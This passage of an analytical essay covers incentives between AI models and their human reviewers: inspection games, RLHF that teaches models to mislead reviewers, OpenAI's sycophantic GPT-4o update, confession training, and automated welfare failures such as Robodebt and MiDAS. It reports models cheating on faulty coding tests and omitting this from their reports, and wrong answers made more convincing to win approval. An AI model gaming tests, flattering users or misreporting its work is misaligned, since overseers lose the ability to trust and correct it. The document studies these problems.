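An office could make overriding safer for reviewers by telling auditors how often the model's flags are wrong, or by accepting a documented second look as a defence against blame. All reviewers would then override more often. If they resemble the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, most of the extra overrides would make decisions worse, so the office would first need to learn which reviewers improve decisions when they override.

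## How do the model's and the reviewer's incentives act on each other?

The effort model treated the AI's error rate as fixed. But if the AI takes more shortcuts when nobody checks, and the reviewer checks less when she finds few shortcuts, each one's behaviour depends on the other's. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and usually describe it with police officers and people tempted to break the law.

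### The inspection game

On each file, the model either does the work or takes a shortcut, such as inventing a reason for a fraud flag without using the bank statements. A shortcut raises the model's payoff by g if nobody notices and lowers it by L if the reviewer catches it. Checking lowers the reviewer's payoff by c, and catching a shortcut raises it by B, which is more than c. We assume for now that a check always reveals a shortcut.

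| | Reviewer checks | Reviewer accepts unread |
|---|---|---|
| Model takes a shortcut | Model −L, reviewer B − c | Model g, reviewer 0 |
| Model does the work | Model 0, reviewer −c | Model 0, reviewer 0 |

No pair of fixed strategies is stable. If the reviewer always checks, the model does better by working honestly. But then her checks find nothing, so she does better by not checking, and the model does better by taking shortcuts again. The only equilibrium is mixed, which means each side chooses its action at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

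Let y be the probability that she checks and x the probability that the model takes a shortcut. A shortcut is worth (1 − y)g − yL to the model on average, and a check is worth xB − c to the reviewer. Setting both to zero gives

y = g/(g + L) and x = c/B

Suppose g = 1, c = 1 and B = 20. The table shows what happens as the model's penalty rises.

| Penalty L | Files checked | Files with a shortcut | Unnoticed shortcuts per 1,000 files |
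|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 40 |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 45 |
| 99 | 1% | 5% | 49.5 |

A harsher penalty makes shortcuts rarer at first. Once the model takes them on fewer than 5% of files, checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time, so she checks less until the model does equally well with or without shortcuts. The rate of shortcuts returns to its original level, and she catches fewer of them.

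To reduce shortcuts, the office has to change the reviewer's payoffs. Halving the cost of a check to 0.5 halves the rate of shortcuts to 2.5% and does not change the rate of checking. Each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour, which *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls the "strategic incentive effect". Blaming the reviewer for false alarms increases shortcuts. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty f for challenging honest work, which raises the rate of shortcuts to (c + f)/(B + f), or 21% when f = 4.

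*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports laboratory experiments on the game and concludes that penalties do deter, because people don't reason through every step of it.

The paradox also disappears if the office can commit to a rate of checking. If it always checked 21% of files, a model facing L = 4 would lose by taking shortcuts, and a larger penalty would let the office check fewer. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) examine a customer whose AI provider might secretly substitute a cheaper model. If the customer can commit to random inspections, it can keep cutting costs by promising ever larger payments after ever rarer inspections, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and they restore an equilibrium by removing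 the power to commit or by limiting the payments. The benefits office would also find commitment hard, because once the threat works, the checks find nothing and a manager with a backlog has good reason to drop them. Sentinel tasks would help, because they reward the reviewer for checking even when the model takes no shortcuts.

### Why a trained model may not play the game

A player in this game responds to how often checks happen, but a deployed model can't do so until its next round of training, and then only if the reviewers' verdicts affect its training reward. If they don't, getting caught has no effect on the model, however large a penalty the office announces.

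A model can still respond to instructions about checking, but in the coding experiment by Ozer and Nti, most did not respond as players in a game would. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, with or without a notice that a human auditor would review their changes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its attempts. When told that the specification took priority over a faulty test and that reporting the conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts, even without the threat of an audit. That comparison was an unplanned addition to the study, but it suggests that some cheating depends on how the model interprets the task.

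Agarwal, Lin and colleagues analyse a solver and an auditor that both learn, and find that training doesn't generally settle at the mixed equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, find something similar among players who copy their more successful peers. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle around the equilibrium. In smaller populations, chance eventually eliminates either crime or honesty, and a high penalty makes crime more likely to be the one eliminated. This is a reason to doubt that penalties never matter once players learn gradually, although the players in this study are not neural networks.

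If no fixed reward keeps both sides behaving well, a developer can keep changing the reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues tried this with small coding models. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. A controller switched among eight reward schemes, favouring those that had recently produced good results. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all responses to 28.6%, while fixed rewards left them at about 60%, but the researchers ran each method only once. On 400 new tasks, the adaptively trained solver was wrong less often than one trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward (57% against 84%), but it abstained much more often and solved fewer tasks.

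### Training on approval

In the inspection game, the reviewer's verdict punishes the model for shortcuts. Much of the training of chat models instead uses the verdict as the reward, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect people's ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to get high predicted ratings.

Suppose a model is right with probability q, and reviewers approve right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Its average approval is

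qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose the model is right half the time (q = 0.5), and the reviewer approves 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and 40% of wrong ones (b = 0.4). Overall approval is then 65%. It rises to 70% if the model becomes right 60% of the time, but also if accuracy stays the same and the wrong answers become convincing enough to raise b to 0.5. Both changes improve the training signal equally, so the training algorithm reinforces whichever occurs first. The model can therefore become more persuasive when wrong without anyone intending it, and without having a concept of deception.

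Approval can also reward something other than correctness. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

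The tests before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the doubts of some expert testers, who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A test based on users' approval is unlikely to catch a model that has learned to win approval by flattering them. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Its account is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

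### Do models learn to mislead their reviewers?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which predates the GPT-4o update, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They rewarded the first using a model that predicted human judgements, and the second for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after this training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

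| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were barely more correct after training. The reviewers spent at least as long on the later outputs and earned more for correct verdicts, so they had not become lazier. The question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests that reviewers tried.

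The results on questions are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of them. According to their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (pieces of words), when the average passage had about 5,000, which made most questions impossible to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

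Chandna and colleagues then gave both models enough of the passage, used a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, though it still did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning may explain part of the difference. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people.

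Wen and colleagues reply that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. In the formula above, a model that cannot see the passage has almost no way to raise q, so only b is left to improve. The experiment may fairly represent approval training when neither the model nor the scorer can access the facts, but it's weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. The programming result is less affected. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

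They also don't dispute the general danger. They say it has already appeared in products trained on feedback from users, which they distinguish from feedback from annotators, the people hired to rate outputs. An annotator can be told to reward correct answers, whereas a user may press thumbs-up just because an answer was pleasant.

Persuasion would also change the inspection game. If a check catches a shortcut only with probability d, the equilibrium rates become

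y = g/(d(g + L)) and x = c/(dB)

Reviewers in the programming experiment caught 70% of wrong programs before the model was trained and 52% afterward. With d = 0.70 and the earlier payoffs (L = 4), the reviewer checks 29% of files and the model takes shortcuts on 7%. With d = 0.52, these rates rise to 38% and 10%. If d fell below 0.2, the model would benefit from taking shortcuts even if the reviewer checked every file.

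### When hurried acceptances become labels

A reviewer's haste can affect the next model even if the current one has learned nothing about persuasion. Wen and colleagues describe how this happens in RLHF. People with little time overlook subtle errors and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model learns to imitate their ratings, so it has the same weaknesses.

In a benefits office, the labels can pass on the model's own mistakes. Suppose claims that include backdated wages are fraudulent 30% of the time, but the model scores them all at 0.72, just high enough to flag them. The reviewer reads one in five of these files properly and decides it correctly. She accepts the other flags unread. The share of these claims that enter the training data as fraud is

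0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 100% = 86%

A new model that fits these labels perfectly will score the claims at 0.86. If the higher score reassures the reviewer and she reads only one file in ten, the share rises to 93%. Her agreement with the model also rises from 86% to 93%, which the office may take as a sign that the model is improving, even though 70% of the people it flags in this group are still honest.

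These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in a real office would depend on how many labels come from unread files. Offices usually record that a reviewer accepted a flag, but not whether the reviewer read the file. One remedy is to have someone decide a random sample of files without seeing the score, and to train the model only on those decisions. The labels would then show fraud in about 30% of these claims. Using only the files that reviewers chose to read closely would take less work, but those files probably looked unusual, so they may not represent the rest.

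### Rewarding a separate honest report

Checking would be easier if the model reported its own shortcuts, and it often has the information to do so. Ozer and Nti had two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, examine the 467 attempts in which an agent cheated, including 103 by GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The agent recognised the conflict between the test and the specification in its reasoning in 97% of these attempts, but explained it clearly in its report to the user in only 30%. Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of 83 cases and Gemini in none of 120.

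If a single reward covers both a model's work and its report on that work, admitting a shortcut can lower the reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward the two separately. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

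The model might try to fool the judge that scores its confession, as well as the grader that scores its work. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Even if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

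OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge missed more and more of these failures in the answers. The same weak judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

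In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure counts cases where the model behaved well, so if it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it failed to confess in 22% of those. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, so training may have improved the reports' thoroughness as much as their honesty. Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to say that its misbehaviour broke a specific requirement. On a test of deliberate underperformance, the results seemed to get worse, mostly because the model admitted giving wrong answers without saying why.

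Other ways of training models to report on themselves have also shown promise. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) taught agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved, and undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 fell from 56% to 6%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) suggests that training a model to confess could make it worse at its main task, because this changes the same parameters that produce its answers. It instead puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model works.

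Confessions do not prevent shortcuts, and a model may not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In the inspection game, confessions would reduce c, the effort of checking, by showing the reviewer where to look. Cutting c from 1 to 0.2 would reduce the equilibrium rate of shortcuts from 5% to 1%, but only if the model loses something when the reviewer catches it taking one. Penalising the shortcuts a model confesses to would create that loss, but it would also give the model a reason to stop confessing. It is safer for developers to use confessions to find and fix the tests that reward cheating.

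Confessions can also weaken the reviewer's incentive to check files without them. Suppose 5% of files contain a shortcut and the model confesses to 90% of those shortcuts. Only about 0.5% of the files without a confession would contain a shortcut, far below the 5% at which a check is worth making when c = 1. The reviewer would do best to read only the files with confessions, and would therefore miss the remaining shortcuts.

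## What did organisations reward in systems that went wrong?

The organisation that deploys a system sets its reviewers' targets, pay and workload, and has incentives of its own. A government department may have promised savings in a budget, and an insurer keeps the money it doesn't spend on care. Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency ran automated systems that demanded money from many people who did not owe it. Patients of the American insurer UnitedHealth allege in court that an algorithm cut short their care. An economic model from 1991 helps explain how rewards can produce such results even if nobody wants them.

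### Paying for the part that is easy to count

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. For example, critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

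In the model, a worker divides a single supply of attention among her tasks. She is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and will divide them however the employer asks. Suppose a reviewer is content with eight hours a day, and working h hours causes her (h − 8)²/2 of strain. The office can count the files she closes but cannot tell how carefully she reads them. Let the value of her day equal the hours she spends reading times the hours she spends closing files, so closing unread files is worth nothing.

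| Bonus per hour of closing files | Hours reading | Hours closing files | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Any bonus for closing files makes an hour of closing them pay more than an hour of reading them, so the employee stops reading. A larger bonus only makes her close more unread files. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, as reading is here, a fixed wage is better than any bonus that rises in proportion to the measured work.

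The result is so stark because an hour on either task tires her equally. In a more general version, doing more of one task only partly crowds out the other. If the measure is exact, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

b = V_m − d · V_u

where V_m is the value of that hour to the employer, V_u is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours it displaces. If V_m is 3, V_u is 5 and d is 0.4, the best bonus is 1. If d is 0.8, it is −1, so the employer should discourage the measured work slightly even though that work is useful. When the two tasks make each other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be above 3.

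Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker, who earns a bonus, and the rest to another, who earns a fixed wage. A benefits office could have one team close files and another, with no volume target, check a sample of those files.

A whole department can be in the reviewer's position. It can count the money it recovers every month, but finding out how much of that money people actually owed takes separate work that perhaps nobody has asked for.

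### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated scheme, known publicly as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. A royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later investigated the scheme, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report. The scheme was part of a budget package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching welfare records against tax records.

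A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a total for the year. When that total didn't match the income she had reported and she did not explain why, the software spread it evenly over the period. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income for the other half. Her $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had $13,000 in unreported income while on benefits.

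The department had evidence of this problem before the launch. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes an internal analysis from 2014 in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, so the figure doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

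Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and could require the employer to provide pay records. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. The recipient now had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

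Recipients had in effect become the reviewers. They were not paid for the work, often had no records, and sometimes didn't know they had been asked to do it because the letter had gone to an old address. If they didn't respond, the software treated that as agreement. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

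A false positive, a debt that the person did not owe, counted towards the savings target unless she disproved it. Missing a real overpayment (a false negative) reduced the savings, and paying staff to gather better evidence would have reduced them too. Karen Harfield, a general manager at the department, told the commission that senior colleagues resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more reviews, according to The New Daily's *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul* (2022).

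Several tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's cases without appealing, but continued to use averaging for everyone else. An appeal would have put the whole scheme at risk to save one debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* notes that the tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero in the hope of ending the case.

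### What it cost to object

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way payments were calculated would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

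People who have kept quiet about a problem may also find it harder to raise later. In 2018 a new head of the Department of Human Services asked its chief lawyer whether the scheme was legal, and the lawyer assured her that it was. The royal commission's explanation, as the Attorney-General's Department summarises it, was that frank advice would have raised the question of why the lawyer had not given it in 2017, putting her at risk of criticism and discipline. The lawyer was one of the four people later cleared of corruption.

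The evidence about frontline staff is less settled. In YourLifeChoices' *Robo-debt whistleblowers lift the lid on the controversial scheme*, a contractor says that managers demanded three finalised reviews a day, and others say that this pressure led staff to cut corners and make mistakes. The department denied that staff had to finalise a set number. If the contractor is right, the quota resembles the reviewer's bonus in the multitask example. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that a compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government, alleging that she was mistreated after telling her superiors that averaging was wrong. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, describes other public servants who told the commission they had felt silenced, some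 of whom left.

Penalties for the people who ran the robodebt scheme came late. An inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The four still in the public service received sanctions ranging from reprimands to demotions, while those who had resigned or retired received none. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, former department head Kathryn Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems.

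The government did not gain in the end. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts, slightly more than the package was supposed to save. But officials could take credit for the expected savings in 2015, and the refunds did not begin until 2020.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency started using software called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. Until August 2015, the software could also make fraud findings without staff involvement. State law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a person wrongly found to have committed fraud over $2,000 could be billed $10,000 before interest. Penalties went into a state fund that could pay for running the agency.

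The agency therefore had a financial reason to prefer false positives, although that doesn't prove anyone chose them for the money. Claimants alleged in lawsuits that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used and treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud. Some said they learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds. As in Robodebt, the people best able to spot the error often didn't know there was anything to correct.

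The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. A larger review found error rates of 85% for findings made by software alone and 44% for those in which staff had taken some part. Staff may not have caused the difference, since they may have handled different kinds of case, but the 44% rate shows that involving a person was far from enough to make the findings reliable. The fully automated cases had no reviewer who might have risked something by objecting.

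In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for due process violations. The ruling allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether every allegation was true. The state then agreed to settle for $20 million.

### nH Predict

nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. A UnitedHealth subsidiary used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people. Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, reports that the proposed class action could cover thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions.

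In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. This target rewards agreement with the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. If it applied to the average over a reviewer's patients, she could approve an extra week for one of them only by cutting time from others, which would discourage her from reading files carefully.

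Such a target would also make the algorithm look accurate. If payment stops on the predicted day and most patients then go home because they can't afford to stay, their records will match the prediction.

The complaint alleges that the tool has an error rate of 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, if an insurer denied 10,000 patients, about 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials may include a smaller share of mistakes, but nobody has checked. Because so few patients appeal, an insurer could lose nearly every appeal and still save money on almost every wrongful denial.

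The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, has been in a federal court in Minnesota since November 2023. In 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims but let the breach of contract claims go ahead. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (September 2026) wrote that the case had also forced the company to hand over internal information. No court has yet found that the tool caused wrongful denials or that staff risked punishment for departing from it.

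### What these cases can't prove

People investigated these systems because they went wrong. If nine in ten public agencies had savings targets, about nine in ten failed systems would come from such agencies even if the targets made no difference. To estimate the targets' effect, researchers would also need to study agencies with similar targets whose systems worked, but royal commissions rarely examine those agencies.

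Nobody knows what would have happened under different rewards. Two of the officials who first developed Robodebt said they believed income averaging was an established method, and the royal commission found no evidence that they knew at that stage that it was unlawful. They might have proposed it without any pressure to save money. Staff who calculated debts by hand must also have made mistakes, but the commission's overview does not give a number.

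Witnesses have incentives too, since officials can reduce their own blame by describing pressure from above or denying that they knew about a problem. Documents from the time are better evidence, particularly when they record a choice that makes sense only under one set of priorities. For example, leaving out the telephone number saved staff time but did not make debts more accurate.

### Requiring a human in the loop

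Lawmakers often respond to the risk of such failures by requiring a person to take part in each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that a human must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. Reviewers are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, many of their overrides make decisions worse, and explanations of its output can lead them to trust it when it is wrong.

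The weakest laws ban only fully automated decisions, so an agency can comply by hiring someone to click "accept". Some laws instead let people request a human review after the decision, but this leaves the work to the person harmed. Many Robodebt recipients would have had trouble using such a right because they could not tell how the department had calculated their debt.

Green's other objection is that requiring a human reviewer makes a bad system easier to defend. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but it relied on judges to correct them and had no evidence that they could. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful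 only if it changes some sentences, and it then needs to be good enough to justify those changes.

For example, suppose a system would save an agency 60 but do 100 of harm to claimants, and the agency would take all the blame. The agency doesn't adopt the system. Now a law lets it go ahead with a reviewer, who catches a fifth of the errors and takes half the blame for the rest. The agency's share of the blame falls to 40, so it adopts the system, and the harm to claimants rises from 0 to 80.

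### The moral crumple zone

The reviewer in that example is what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The reviewer takes blame that would otherwise fall on the agency, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In a Detroit case that Green describes, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The investigators did make a mistake, but it was predictable, and they had not chosen the system.

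Blame sometimes reaches beyond the person closest to the decision. The Robodebt inquiries made findings against senior officials, although this took years and a change of government. The scheme also had few reviewers to blame, because its designers had removed most of them to save money.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known rule of this kind. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those that decide who gets public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

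These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The Act therefore deals with the reviewer's tools and authority more than with her rewards. An employer who gives her only two minutes per file could arguably be failing to provide "necessary support", but neither article sets a minimum time or forbids a daily target for closing files. Green reports that automation bias persists even when people are trained and clearly instructed to check, so making a reviewer aware of it may not help much. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) makes a similar criticism of new American state laws, arguing that time pressure and productivity targets can make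 it rational for officials to defer to the machine.

### When a required reviewer can help

Much of the evidence against human oversight comes from algorithms that predict about as well as people do, or better. Good predictions are hard to improve on, but MiDAS and Robodebt made errors that ordinary office work could uncover. Before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask an employer what someone had earned in each fortnight, which was the information that averaging lacked. A reviewer with that power and enough time would not have needed special skill at judging algorithms. Reviewers can still miss obvious errors, as physicians did when they kept following a failing diagnostic AI.

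Green cites an encouraging case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. It is hard to know in advance which offices will resemble this one. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and others proposed in 2024. The overseer needs to understand the system, have the self-control to act on her own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. A target for agreeing with the model makes her less likely to share those aims, and fear of punishment makes it harder for her to act on her own judgement.

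The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency consult frontline staff when designing new programs and give them an open way to report problems. It also called for a body with the power to audit automated decisions. An outside auditor has no savings target to meet and doesn't depend on the agency's managers for promotion, so an auditor risks less by objecting than a compliance officer does.

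Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The public would then have to approve the agency's case for using the algorithm. This would change the agency's incentives as well as the reviewer's, because a reviewer who could not catch errors would no longer help the agency get its system approved. An agency could test its reviewers on old files whose correct outcomes it knows, but the results would be informative only if the reviewers had the same workload and targets in the test as they will have afterwards.

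## Which incentives can be read from a causal diagram?

An organisation can find some bad incentives before a system goes into service by drawing a diagram of what affects what, without estimating probabilities or costs. If no chain of causes runs from a model's output through the reviewer to the model's reward, the model cannot increase its reward by influencing the reviewer, whatever those numbers are. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives exact tests of this kind for four incentives.

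### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node represents the actor's choice, a utility node represents what the actor is trying to maximise (here, reward), and a chance node represents any other variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the actor sees that variable before choosing. Arrows never form a loop, and none leave a utility node.

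Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that the actor chooses well and use the diagram to predict what it will do. A policy is the actor's rule for choosing based on what it sees, and an optimal policy has the highest expected reward.

Suppose the benefits office has a model that reads a claimant's documents and writes a case summary. The reviewer reads the summary, sometimes opens the documents too, and forms a belief about whether the summary is right. Her workload also affects this belief. She then approves or rejects the summary, and the developer trains the model on her verdict, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The model also sees the claim's reference number, which affects nothing else.

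circumstances → documents → **summary** → reviewer's belief → verdict → **reward**

documents → reviewer's belief ← workload

reference number → **summary**

The summary is the decision and the reward is the utility.

### The four incentives

| Incentive on a variable X | What it means | Test in the diagram | Where it can arise in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The actor could earn more by seeing X before deciding | Add an arrow from X to the decision. Information can still flow from X to the reward when we already know the decision and the actor's other observations | Documents, workload |
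| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision after some change in X | Delete the information links that have no value of information. A directed path runs from X to the decision | Circumstances, documents |
| Value of control | The actor could earn more if it could set X | After the same deletion, a directed path runs from X to the reward | Circumstances, documents, workload, belief, verdict |
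| Instrumental control incentive | The actor can change its reward by using its decision to influence X | A directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward | Belief, verdict |

A directed path follows the arrows, but information can also flow against them. Wet grass, for example, is evidence of rain but does not cause it. Information passes along a chain A → B → C, or between two effects of a common cause, A ← B → C, until somebody observes B. When A and C are both causes of B, they carry no information about each other unless somebody observes B or one of its effects. The value-of-information test applies these rules to every path between X and the reward. It covers only variables that the decision does not affect, since the actor can't see the results of a choice before making it.

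The documents have value of information only because the reviewer sometimes opens them. If she never did, they could affect the reward only through the summary. The model could then get as much reward by inventing a persuasive case as by reading the file. The disputed experiment on misleading reviewers had a similar structure, because its reward model never received the passage the questions were about.

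The reviewer's workload also has value of information. A model that could observe it might write differently for a reviewer with forty files to read than for one with four.

Response incentives are sometimes desirable. For example, a model should respond to an instruction to shut down. Everitt and colleagues also give an invented example of an unfair one, in which a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Gender is unrelated to grades, but race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects later grades. The predictor has a response incentive on race because of this path through the school, even though race is not an input and adding it would not improve predictions once the school is known. There is no response incentive on gender, although gender is an input. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the response incentive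 on race disappears. Race then has value of information, so the predictor would use a proxy for race if one later got into its inputs.

Value of control can exaggerate what an actor will try to do, because it covers things the actor cannot influence. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it had no way to bring that about. Similarly, the summary model might benefit from a tired reviewer, but no arrow runs from the summary to her workload. The instrumental control incentive excludes such cases.

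### Why a path reveals an instrumental control incentive

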